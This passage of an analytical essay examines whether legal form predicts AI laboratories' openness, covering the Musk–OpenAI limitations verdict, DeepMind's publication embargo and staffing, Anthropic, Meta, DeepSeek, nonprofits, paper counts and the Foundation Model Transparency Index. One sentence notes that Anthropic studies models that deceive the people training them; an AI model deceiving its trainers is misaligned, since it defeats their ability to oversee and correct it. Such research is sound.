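The outcome of the case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). Because he sued in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. For a third claim, the date was November 2021. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged harm before the cut-off date. Musk said he only understood the full extent of OpenAI's change in 2023.

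In September 2020, the month Microsoft received its exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk tweeted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, an analysis written before the verdict, says the defendants used the tweet against him to show that he had doubts long before August 2021. It describes the limitations defence as less certain to succeed than it looked, because if the outcome were clear, the judge could have decided the point before trial. Schrager reported in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that the judge had treated it as a factual dispute and left it to the jury.

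On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had waited too long to sue. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, the verdict form told jurors to skip the remaining questions about a claim once they found it was late. The jurors therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped.

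OpenAI's biggest retreat from publishing its methods, the GPT-4 report of March 2023, came after all three cut-off dates and so fell within the time limits. But Musk's claims were mostly about the nonprofit and its money, and jurors decided only that he could have brought those claims earlier.

Musk said he would appeal and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". An appeal may be difficult because higher courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. According to the German broadcaster DW, Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

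The appeal had not formally begun by mid-August 2026. Other parts of the lawsuit were still open, and a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on everything before appealing. On 19 May Musk asked the judge to make an exception and enter a final judgment on the charity claims alone. Mondaq reports that she had not done so and that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. (News that xAI had gone to the same appeals court concerns a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.)

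The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding rivals and that its exclusive arrangements with Microsoft for technology and computing shut competitors out. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims because AI companies compete so fiercely. In July she appointed another judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to MLex (2026). A settlement could end the whole dispute without any court deciding what OpenAI's founders had promised to share.

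## Google DeepMind and other laboratories: does legal form predict openness?

Google DeepMind's history is somewhat easier to interpret than OpenAI's. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, but the lab now publishes less about its best models than it did for most of that time, so a change of legal form can't explain the decline.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It was never a nonprofit. Venture capitalists funded its early research, and its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) are the accounts of an ordinary British limited company. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, Hassabis wasn't keen to join Google but disliked spending his time raising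 money. He had turned down a higher offer from Facebook.

Hassabis gave up control of the laboratory in return for money and computers, much as OpenAI's founders accepted investors five years later. DeepMind's managers then spent several years trying to regain some of that control. Their proposals included a partial separation from Google and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). They also wanted more say over research decisions, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to Audioboom's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), the notes to a Wall Street Journal podcast. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

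Commercial ownership did not quickly make DeepMind secretive, either after 2014 or after April 2021. In July 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2022 it published the Chinchilla finding that Meta used for LLaMA. Google paid for this research, but DeepMind operated for years without pressure to add to Google's profits, as Albergotti (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

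### Google decides to share less

Three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then, Dean had run his department like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

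Under the new policy, Google would release a paper only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Those papers did help, since OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's Transformer.

Under a rule like this, a paper on a better training method might wait only two months if Google could put the method into a product that quickly, but rivals would have to wait two years if the product team took that long. Methods therefore stay hidden longest when Google is slow to use them, as it was with the Transformer.

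Dean gave his instruction in February 2023, and in March OpenAI published its GPT-4 report without the model's size or training method. Google was part of a listed company and OpenAI was a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, yet they began withholding their methods within weeks of each other. The success of ChatGPT explains this better than either company's legal form. OpenAI now had a product to protect, and Google had seen that a competitor could turn Google's published research into a popular product first.

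DeepMind was still separate from Dean's department at that point. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to create Google DeepMind and "significantly accelerate" progress in AI (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). The merged laboratory took charge of Gemini, the family of models with which Google competes against OpenAI. By February 2024 Google had revealed little about how Gemini worked, according to Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (2024).

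DeepMind belonged to Google both before and after the merger. What changed was how much Google's other businesses depended on its research.

### The 2025 embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's position in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind had also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

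Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper for general use now. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. This reply is consistent with the scientists' account, because a laboratory can still publish under an embargo. The laboratory may also sincerely think that it must accept a delay to be allowed to publish at all.

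The embargo fits the economic prediction that a laboratory will delay publishing the methods that help its rivals most before it delays others. Six months could matter in AI. The follower in Gan's model of diffusion starts six months behind, so the embargo would keep a new method from it for as long as its initial gap.

Some of the reported restrictions have little to do with protecting methods. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such a paper would teach rivals little about building a better model, but it would be useful to customers and to people who study the technology's risks. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company trying to win customers from OpenAI might be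 expected to publish that work, unless it feared that OpenAI would publish similar work about its models in return.

Seven scientists are a small part of a laboratory with about 6,000 employees, and people who are unhappy with a policy may be more willing to talk to a newspaper. Their account is good evidence that the rules became stricter, especially since DeepMind did not deny it, but it doesn't show how many papers DeepMind delayed or refused, or how many of those would have helped a competitor.

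Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. The reported embargo covers generative AI, so a future system for biology might be exempt. But DeepMind had already become less open about AlphaFold before 2025. It described AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024 without releasing the code, then released it for non-commercial use six months later, after scientists complained. Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses AlphaFold to look for new drugs, so DeepMind again had a commercial reason to be less open.

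Hassabis has said that commercial pressure is a reason for sharing less. In January 2026 he told Albergotti that companies could no longer share some things as openly, "which is a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". He also thought that the decline in openness was one of the things slowing AI, and that slower progress might be good because society had a lot to think through first. Albergotti notes that people at leading laboratories usually tell him secrecy makes no difference, because researchers change employers so often that the work might as well be public. Hassabis disagreed but did not say how large the effect was.

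Demis Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared that the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. If it loses that autonomy, it may well publish even less about Gemini.

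DeepMind has also restricted what its staff can say about the company. Some of its British contracts forbade employees from criticising Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. After staff protested in autumn 2026, Google told them it would not enforce the clause against people who left. It removed the lifelong part from contracts for new employees but did not change existing contracts. Such a clause does more to keep warnings from the public than to protect methods from rivals, who can hire the researcher. Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing employees promise not to criticise it, even though it was under a nonprofit's control, so legal form doesn't predict this kind of secrecy either.

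### Did the policy drive researchers away?

If researchers value publishing, some should leave when a laboratory restricts it. In August 2026 Nolan reported staffing figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of hires for such jobs in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

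Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. But current and former staff told Nolan about other things happening at the same time, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and suddenly had to build products for Google. Researchers could dislike that change even if DeepMind let them publish everything.

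Growth alone may explain part of the decline. If a laboratory hires 600 people and loses 5% of its staff each year, it loses 50 people when it has 1,000 employees and hires 12 for each of them. When it has 3,000 employees, it loses 150 and hires only four for each, although nobody has become more likely to leave. DeepMind's share of new hires could also fall without recruits finding it less attractive, because its competitors were expanding much faster. Research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

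Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold the methods behind their best models, so those who joined them do not seem to have left mainly to publish more freely. DeepMind's publication policy might still have contributed. In the study of biologists' job offers described earlier, firms that let scientists publish paid less. A researcher might have accepted lower pay at DeepMind while she could publish, then moved to Anthropic for more money once DeepMind's rules changed and she would have to be secretive at either lab.

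Specialists in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, the subjects the embargo covered, made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science. The embargo could explain this pattern, but so could rivals' pay offers, which were highest for experts in language models. However, the AlphaFold team, whose work fell outside the embargo's reported subject, lost 13 of the 29 authors Zeki counted on the AlphaFold 2 paper.

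Zeki calls the difference in language models a net loss. Language-model specialists became a smaller share of the staff, but their number probably did not fall. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, about 19 language-model specialists left and 31 arrived for every 100 departures.

A better test would compare researchers in the same subject, with similar outside offers, before and after DeepMind changed its publication rules for some of them. Without that comparison, the figures show that DeepMind became less dominant in hiring, but not how much its publication policy contributed.

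### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic has shareholders, but an independent trust elects four of its seven directors. It publishes a lot about safety, including studies of what happens inside its models and of models that deceive the people training them. It has never released the weights of its Claude models or explained in detail how it trains them. In 2024 Albergotti reported that Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Anthropic gave a different reason in March 2023, writing that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress.

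Both reasons could be true, and they lead to the same decision, so Anthropic's behaviour can't show which matters more. Anthropic has also published safety methods that are useful to competitors. In December 2022 its researchers described constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and then a model, rather than a person, judges which answers are less harmful. This makes a model better behaved and saves paying people for those judgments, so a company concerned only with its lead would probably have kept the method secret.

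The trust may help keep Anthropic publishing safety research, since the directors it elects could object if the company stopped to save money. However, Anthropic published safety papers before the trust elected any directors, so the founders' convictions are enough to explain the practice.

Meta is an ordinary commercial company, and for several years it was the most open of the large American ones. In February 2024 Albergotti called it the lone outlier among them because it made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. When it released Llama 3.1 that July, it also published a paper of about 90 pages that gave the size of the largest model (405 billion parameters), the amount and mixture of training text, the settings, and even the number of interruptions in 54 days of training (466, of which 419 were unexpected). A rival planning a training run on thousands of chips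 could learn from the paper what was likely to go wrong.

Mark Zuckerberg explained at the time that selling access to models was not Meta's business model. A year later he wrote that safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it made open, and by 2026 the company was developing a closed model. By then it had also spent heavily to catch up with its rivals, and a company that expects to have one of the best models has more to lose by giving it away. Meta was a listed company under Zuckerberg's control throughout.

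### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a private company, and it publishes more about its methods than any of the leading American laboratories. In December 2024 it released the weights of its V3 model and a report on how the model was built. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. DeepSeek described the software techniques it used to train V3 efficiently on the less powerful chips that China could buy. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

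The next month DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. DeepSeek explained how it had rewarded the model for correct answers and let it develop its own way of reasoning, and described two approaches that had failed. Reports of failures are particularly helpful to competitors, who can avoid repeating them. However, DeepSeek did not release its training data.

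DeepSeek is a private company, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing technology and that openness helps attract talented people. DeepSeek could also afford to earn little from its models because a hedge fund backed it. It also had more to gain from attention than a famous laboratory would. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, and a closed model from an unfamiliar Chinese company would have been easier to ignore or disbelieve.

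### Three nonprofits

The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen established in Seattle in 2014, comes close to disclosing everything. When it released its language model OLMo in February 2024, it also published the training data, the code, records of the training run and copies of the model from different stages of training. Another laboratory could repeat the work from the beginning, or change one part of the process and measure the effect.

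The institute gives up little by being open, because its purpose is to help other researchers and it has no leading product to protect. Its funders also want openness. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised it $152 million to build open models for scientists. Anthropic's spending commitments are nearly 6,000 times as large. Funders who pay for openness can keep a nonprofit open, but nobody has yet tried this with a model as expensive as the leading ones.

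EleutherAI is an even more informative case because it was open before it had a legal form. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online to build a free alternative to GPT-3. They published a large collection of training text called the Pile and several models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, and set up a nonprofit to employ people only in 2023. That year they also released Pythia, a family of models with 154 saved stages of training for each, so that researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. Part of any link between nonprofit status and openness may therefore arise because founders who already favor openness prefer nonprofits.

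The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also a nonprofit, took the opposite approach in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it specifically decided to release it. MIRI thought some of its ideas about how AI systems work might help others build more capable systems, which it considered likely to be catastrophic. It also wanted its researchers to be free to think without considering at every step whether an idea was safe to publish.

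MIRI had no product to sell and no investors, so it can't have withheld research to protect revenue. This makes it the clearest case of an organisation withholding research because it feared the consequences. But it is only partly comparable to the others, because it does theoretical research and does not build large models. Outsiders also can't judge how much its secrecy achieved, since they don't know whether the withheld research would have helped anyone. MIRI said in 2020 that the research had largely failed to produce the results it hoped for.

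### Legal form against openness

The table sorts the organisations by legal form and by what they publish about the methods behind their most capable systems. OpenAI is in the first row because a nonprofit controls it, although it also has shareholders.

| | Publishes most of its methods | Withholds most of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit, or under a nonprofit's control** | Allen Institute for AI; EleutherAI; OpenAI until 2022 | MIRI since 2018; OpenAI since 2023 |
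| **Company with private owners or shareholders** | DeepSeek; Meta with its Llama models; DeepMind until 2022 | Google DeepMind since 2023; Anthropic (except safety research); Meta, in part, by 2026 |

Neither legal form guarantees openness or secrecy, since both nonprofit and for-profit laboratories include open and secretive ones. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all became less open while remaining in the same legal category. Nonprofit status might still make openness more likely, but other differences between the organisations explain more of the variation in openness.

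The nonprofits that depend on donors or grants also seem to be at the extremes of openness. The Allen Institute and EleutherAI publish nearly everything, while MIRI decided to publish very little by default. This agrees with the economic theory, in which a nonprofit's purpose and leaders determine whether it publishes to help researchers or withholds work for fear of helping the wrong people. Three organisations are too few to conclude much from, though, especially as none of them has had to pay for a leading model.

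### Position in the race

The organisations that withhold their methods mostly have the best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all been at or near the front, while DeepSeek, Meta, the Allen Institute and EleutherAI have mostly been behind. A laboratory that is behind has fewer valuable methods to protect and may gain from publishing, because outsiders can improve its work and customers have less reason to pay the leaders for something they can get free.

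Competitive rank does less to explain when Google changed its policy. Google restricted publication in February 2023, when it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 its Gemini models were good enough to alarm OpenAI. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Google had fallen behind again and missed three deadlines for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google tightened its rules both when it was behind and when it was catching up, and a company that is behind in products can still have research that the leader would like to read.

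Openness might also be part of the reason that the open laboratories are behind, because a laboratory that publishes its methods helps others overtake it. DeepSeek is some evidence against this, since it rose from obscurity to close to the leaders while publishing its methods.

### Source of income

A laboratory's income seems to explain its openness better than its legal form does. Axios reports that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. As long as DeepMind's papers did not threaten Google's advertising income, Google lost little by letting competitors read them. That changed when people started asking ChatGPT questions they would previously have typed into Google.

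The economic theory predicted that companies with other sources of income would stay open for longer than companies that sell access to models. Meta and Google both earn most of their money from advertising. Meta did stay open for longer, but Google started withholding research a month before OpenAI published its GPT-4 report. This may be because a rival's better chatbot can draw people away from Google's search engine but is less likely to draw them away from Meta's Instagram. If so, whether publishing a method would endanger a company's income matters more than where that income comes from.

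DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because it sells access to its models and publishes its methods anyway. Its hedge fund money may have made sales less important. MIRI doesn't fit at all, since it is funded by donations and withheld its research.

### Beliefs about danger

People who fear AI most seem more willing to withhold research. MIRI's leaders thought advanced AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's research laboratory for years, thought such fears were exaggerated and argued for openness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. These practical objections hold whether or not Anthropic benefits from them.

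Restrictions on open models would benefit Anthropic by hindering its competitors. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have suggested that the biggest companies could use safety rules to entrench themselves. Axios also quotes defenders of open models who say researchers need them because they can study and modify them more freely. Amodei's argument applies to weights, not training methods. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding those is the danger of faster progress.

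Beliefs about danger alone do not easily explain DeepMind's record. Legg was worried about advanced AI before he helped found the company, and its founders asked for an ethics board when they sold it to Google. DeepMind still published its methods for years afterwards. The founders may have thought the danger was still far away. But when Hassabis explained in 2026 why companies now share less, he talked about commercial pressure.

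The same fear can also lead to opposite policies. Some of EleutherAI's founders worried about advanced AI and released models partly so that independent researchers could study its dangers. MIRI's leaders had similar worries but decided to keep their research private. Predicting a laboratory's publication policy from its beliefs about danger therefore also requires knowing what it expects outsiders to do with its work.

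### How much so few cases can show

The comparison is weak, because chance could easily produce the same pattern. If Meta counts as closed, three of the eight organisations currently publish most of their methods, and two of those three are nonprofits. Assigning the label "open" to three of the eight at random would give at least two of the labels to the four in the nonprofit row half the time.

The result depends on how one sorts the laboratories. If one leaves out MIRI because it doesn't build large models, and moves OpenAI to the second row because it has shareholders, both remaining nonprofits are open but only one of the five companies is. That would happen by chance one time in seven, or two times in seven if Meta counts as open. Even this arrangement, the most favourable to nonprofits, isn't strong evidence, and choosing it after seeing the results would make the evidence look stronger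 than it is.

The laboratories also influence one another, so they aren't eight independent tests. They hire from the same group of researchers, ChatGPT changed the incentives of several at once, and a laboratory may publish less because its competitors do. Adding more small nonprofits to the table would not help much, because they would differ from OpenAI and Google in size and revenue as well as in legal form.

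Single cases can still rule out simple claims about legal form and openness. MIRI shows that a nonprofit may choose secrecy, and DeepSeek shows that a private company may publish valuable methods. DeepMind shows that a laboratory can become more secretive without changing owners. None of these cases shows how much a nonprofit with Google's revenue and rivals would publish.

A slightly better comparison may come from Discovery Loop, the company that Jeff Dean left Google to start in August 2026. It is a public benefit corporation and Google is investing in it, according to Axios. Its founders worked under Google's publication rules, and Dean introduced the 2023 restrictions. If they now published methods that Google would have held back, the company's legal form might be the reason, but so might the fact that it is new and has little revenue to protect.

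## Counts of papers and scores of transparency

Eight organisations are too few to rule out chance. Researchers have also counted papers from hundreds of companies and scored the best-known developers on what they disclose. These larger studies are less affected by chance, but a count gives the paper that introduced the Transformer the same weight as a paper nobody used.

### Start-ups that publish nothing

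In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, on 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. Of these, 166 had never led a published research paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*.

Loisel and his co-authors looked only for papers that a company had led. Such counts usually treat the first and last authors as the leaders, because the first has typically done most of the work and the last runs the research group. A start-up whose engineer appears in the middle of a university's list of authors gets no credit under this rule. The rule is reasonable for finding out who does research, but less so for studying how insights spread, since readers can learn the engineer's methods from a paper wherever her name appears.

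The start-ups accounted for 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%. (Herald Business' English article says they led these papers, while its Korean version, 장's *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편*, says only that they were involved.) Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the start-ups' papers since 1998 and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, and Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, 26.6%.

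OpenAI's large share doesn't show that it is open now. Citations build up over many years, and researchers still cite papers that OpenAI published before it stopped explaining its methods in 2023. A laboratory could stay at the top of such a table long after it stopped sharing its methods.

The share also doesn't show that a nonprofit parent makes a company publish more. Megvii, which has no nonprofit parent, had 53 papers with more than 200 citations each, while OpenAI had 30. The study couldn't include pure nonprofits such as the Allen Institute, because they have no stock for investors to value.

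Only eight researchers at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had written five or more papers. Many of those employees presumably don't do research, so the comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat more secretive than it is. Of the 1,988 company authors in the study, 38% also held a post at a university or research institute. Much of what these companies publish may therefore come from people whose academic careers depend on publishing.

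The study also found almost no correlation between a start-up's valuation and its number of papers (0.017, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which bears on the idea that companies publish to impress investors. Herald Business reports that the researchers concluded investors pay almost no attention to a company's academic record. But the correlation could also be near zero because two opposite effects cancel out. Papers might attract investors to a young company, while a company that is already valuable has more reason to keep its methods secret.

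The study leaves out Google and Meta, two of the largest corporate publishers of AI research, because they are listed companies. It also leaves out the technical reports and blog posts that companies put on their own websites, since it covers only the scientific literature. Anthropic publishes many of its studies of what happens inside its models on its website, where rivals can read them as easily as journal articles.

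A company with no papers may have nothing to withhold, since many start-ups build products on other companies' models and make few discoveries of their own. Ioannidis became known for criticising the "stealth research" of Theranos, a blood-testing company that published no evidence for its technology and turned out to be a fraud. His concern is that outsiders can't check what such companies claim. The number of papers a company publishes is a better guide to how well outsiders can check its claims than to how many useful methods it keeps from rivals.

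### Company papers at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and Google and Meta publish there too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined all 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. A language model read each paper, and the researchers checked 160 of its assessments by hand. The share of experimental papers with at least one author from a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

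Companies' share of papers can fall while their number of papers rises. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. If a conference grew from 5,000 papers to 10,000 while the companies' share fell from 30% to 20%, their papers would increase from 1,500 to 2,000. Universities and companies outside the small group of leading laboratories could also account for much of the change.

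Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, found a similar peak by tracking who funded papers instead of who employed their authors. They searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for the names of companies that funded the work. Companies funded less than 2% of papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The study did not cover NeurIPS, one of the most important conferences, and authors sometimes forget to name their funders.

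Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving from conferences to cheaper and faster ways of publishing. Meta posted its LLaMA report online without submitting it to a conference, and OpenAI put the GPT-4 report on its own website. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention cost-cutting and the pandemic, which made researchers more used to posting papers online.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for this decline because the funding data end in 2022, before Google and OpenAI began withholding their methods. DeepMind published the Chinchilla finding that year, when the companies' share was already falling. A count of conference papers would also leave out both the LLaMA and GPT-4 reports, although only the LLaMA report explained how to build its model.

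Companies could also publish less without losing much influence. The median company-funded paper published between 2018 and 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those that named no funder. Part of the difference comes from the software and datasets that companies publish, which other researchers cite when they use them. Even so, losing one company paper could matter more to other researchers than losing several other papers.

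### Fewer papers, better documented

As the companies' share of papers fell, the papers themselves became easier to repeat. Coakley and colleagues checked each one for seven kinds of information:

- the code
- a public dataset
- how the authors divided the data between training and testing
- an outline of the algorithm in pseudocode
- the hardware
- the software versions
- the settings of the experiment

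Across all authors, the share of papers that provided code and used public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

Coakley and colleagues used these figures to estimate how many results another team could reproduce. In an earlier study, researchers had succeeded with 86% of papers that shared code and data and 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the first group and 27% in the second, so the estimate is

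0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%,

up from 28% in 2014. The two success rates come from only 22 papers, so the estimate is rough. It also counts papers based on private data as impossible to reproduce.

The study compared how often papers with a company author and academic papers supplied each of the seven items, at each conference and in each year. Company papers did better in 200 of the 378 comparisons, academic papers in 177, and one was a tie. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. But academic papers usually did better until 2017, and company papers from 2018 onwards.

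If companies published only research with little commercial value, they would publish fewer but better documented papers. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 papers a year. Forty describe methods used in its best products, and it shares the code for half of them. The other 60 are on subjects with little commercial value, and it shares the code for 54. It therefore shares code for 74% of its papers. If it stops publishing the first 40, the figure rises to 90%, even though it releases no extra code and withholds all of its most valuable methods.

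Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research, with code and data that no longer give the company an advantage. The economic theory described earlier predicted the same pattern.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement began before companies could have withdrawn many papers. Company papers overtook academic ones in 2018, when the companies' share was at or near its peak. Code sharing was becoming normal throughout the field in those years, and companies with professional software engineers may have found it easier to prepare their code for others.

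A better test would separate the papers by subject. If laboratories were withholding what rivals could use, company papers on training language models should have declined more than those on, say, medical images. Coakley and colleagues leave comparing subfields to future work.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, wherever they publish it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 questions about its most important model. A company earns one point for each question on which it discloses enough to meet a written standard. For example, the researchers ask it to name its five main sources for each kind of training data it acquires.

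The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 questions. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, mostly training data and computing. The other 66 cover the finished model and what happens after its release, including its risks, the rules for using it and its effects on the economy.

Thirteen companies scored 40.69 on average. IBM had the highest score at 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had the lowest at 14. The companies fell into three groups:

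| Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then lost most of that gain in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change in procedure. The researchers had previously relied on information that was already public, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each.

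Changes to the index also explain part of the fall in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the questions, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 46, still well below 58.

Some companies clearly became less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test score comes from the model having already seen the answers.

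Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the whole field, also says that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. This is not independent confirmation if it rests on the same scores. According to a summary of the survey by Secure Privacy, a software vendor, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing training data make-up, parameter counts and training length for several of their largest systems.

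Those figures can help a competitor plan. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it trains on. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so a competitor could work out that training took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. It could then estimate how many chips it would need, although it would still need the right training method.

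### Do the scores follow legal form?

OpenAI was the only one of the 13 under a nonprofit's control, and the researchers scored no independent nonprofit. A proper comparison of nonprofits with companies is therefore impossible. The changes from 2024 to 2025 still allow a small check, since Wan and colleagues list them for six developers:

| Company | Legal form when scored in 2025 | Change in score since 2024 |
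|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Listed company | −2 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | −5 |
| Google | Listed company | −6 |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit's control | −14 |
| Meta | Listed company | −29 |
| Mistral | Private company | −37 |

The listed companies had both the smallest fall in score and one of the largest. OpenAI's score fell by more than Google's, although a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The researchers had finished scoring before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic disclosed enough to earn all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, and several more. The two it missed were for rewards offered to people who report faults and for rules on keeping and deleting data. Both laboratories had stated public purposes, so this difference must have some other cause.

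A company's customers seem to matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the three highest scores, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that buys a model may want to know where its training data came from, in case of a copyright lawsuit, and can ask before signing the contract. Someone using a free chatbot has less reason to ask and much less bargaining power. Some disclosures also help to sell the product, although the economic theory mostly treated disclosure as something that helps rivals.

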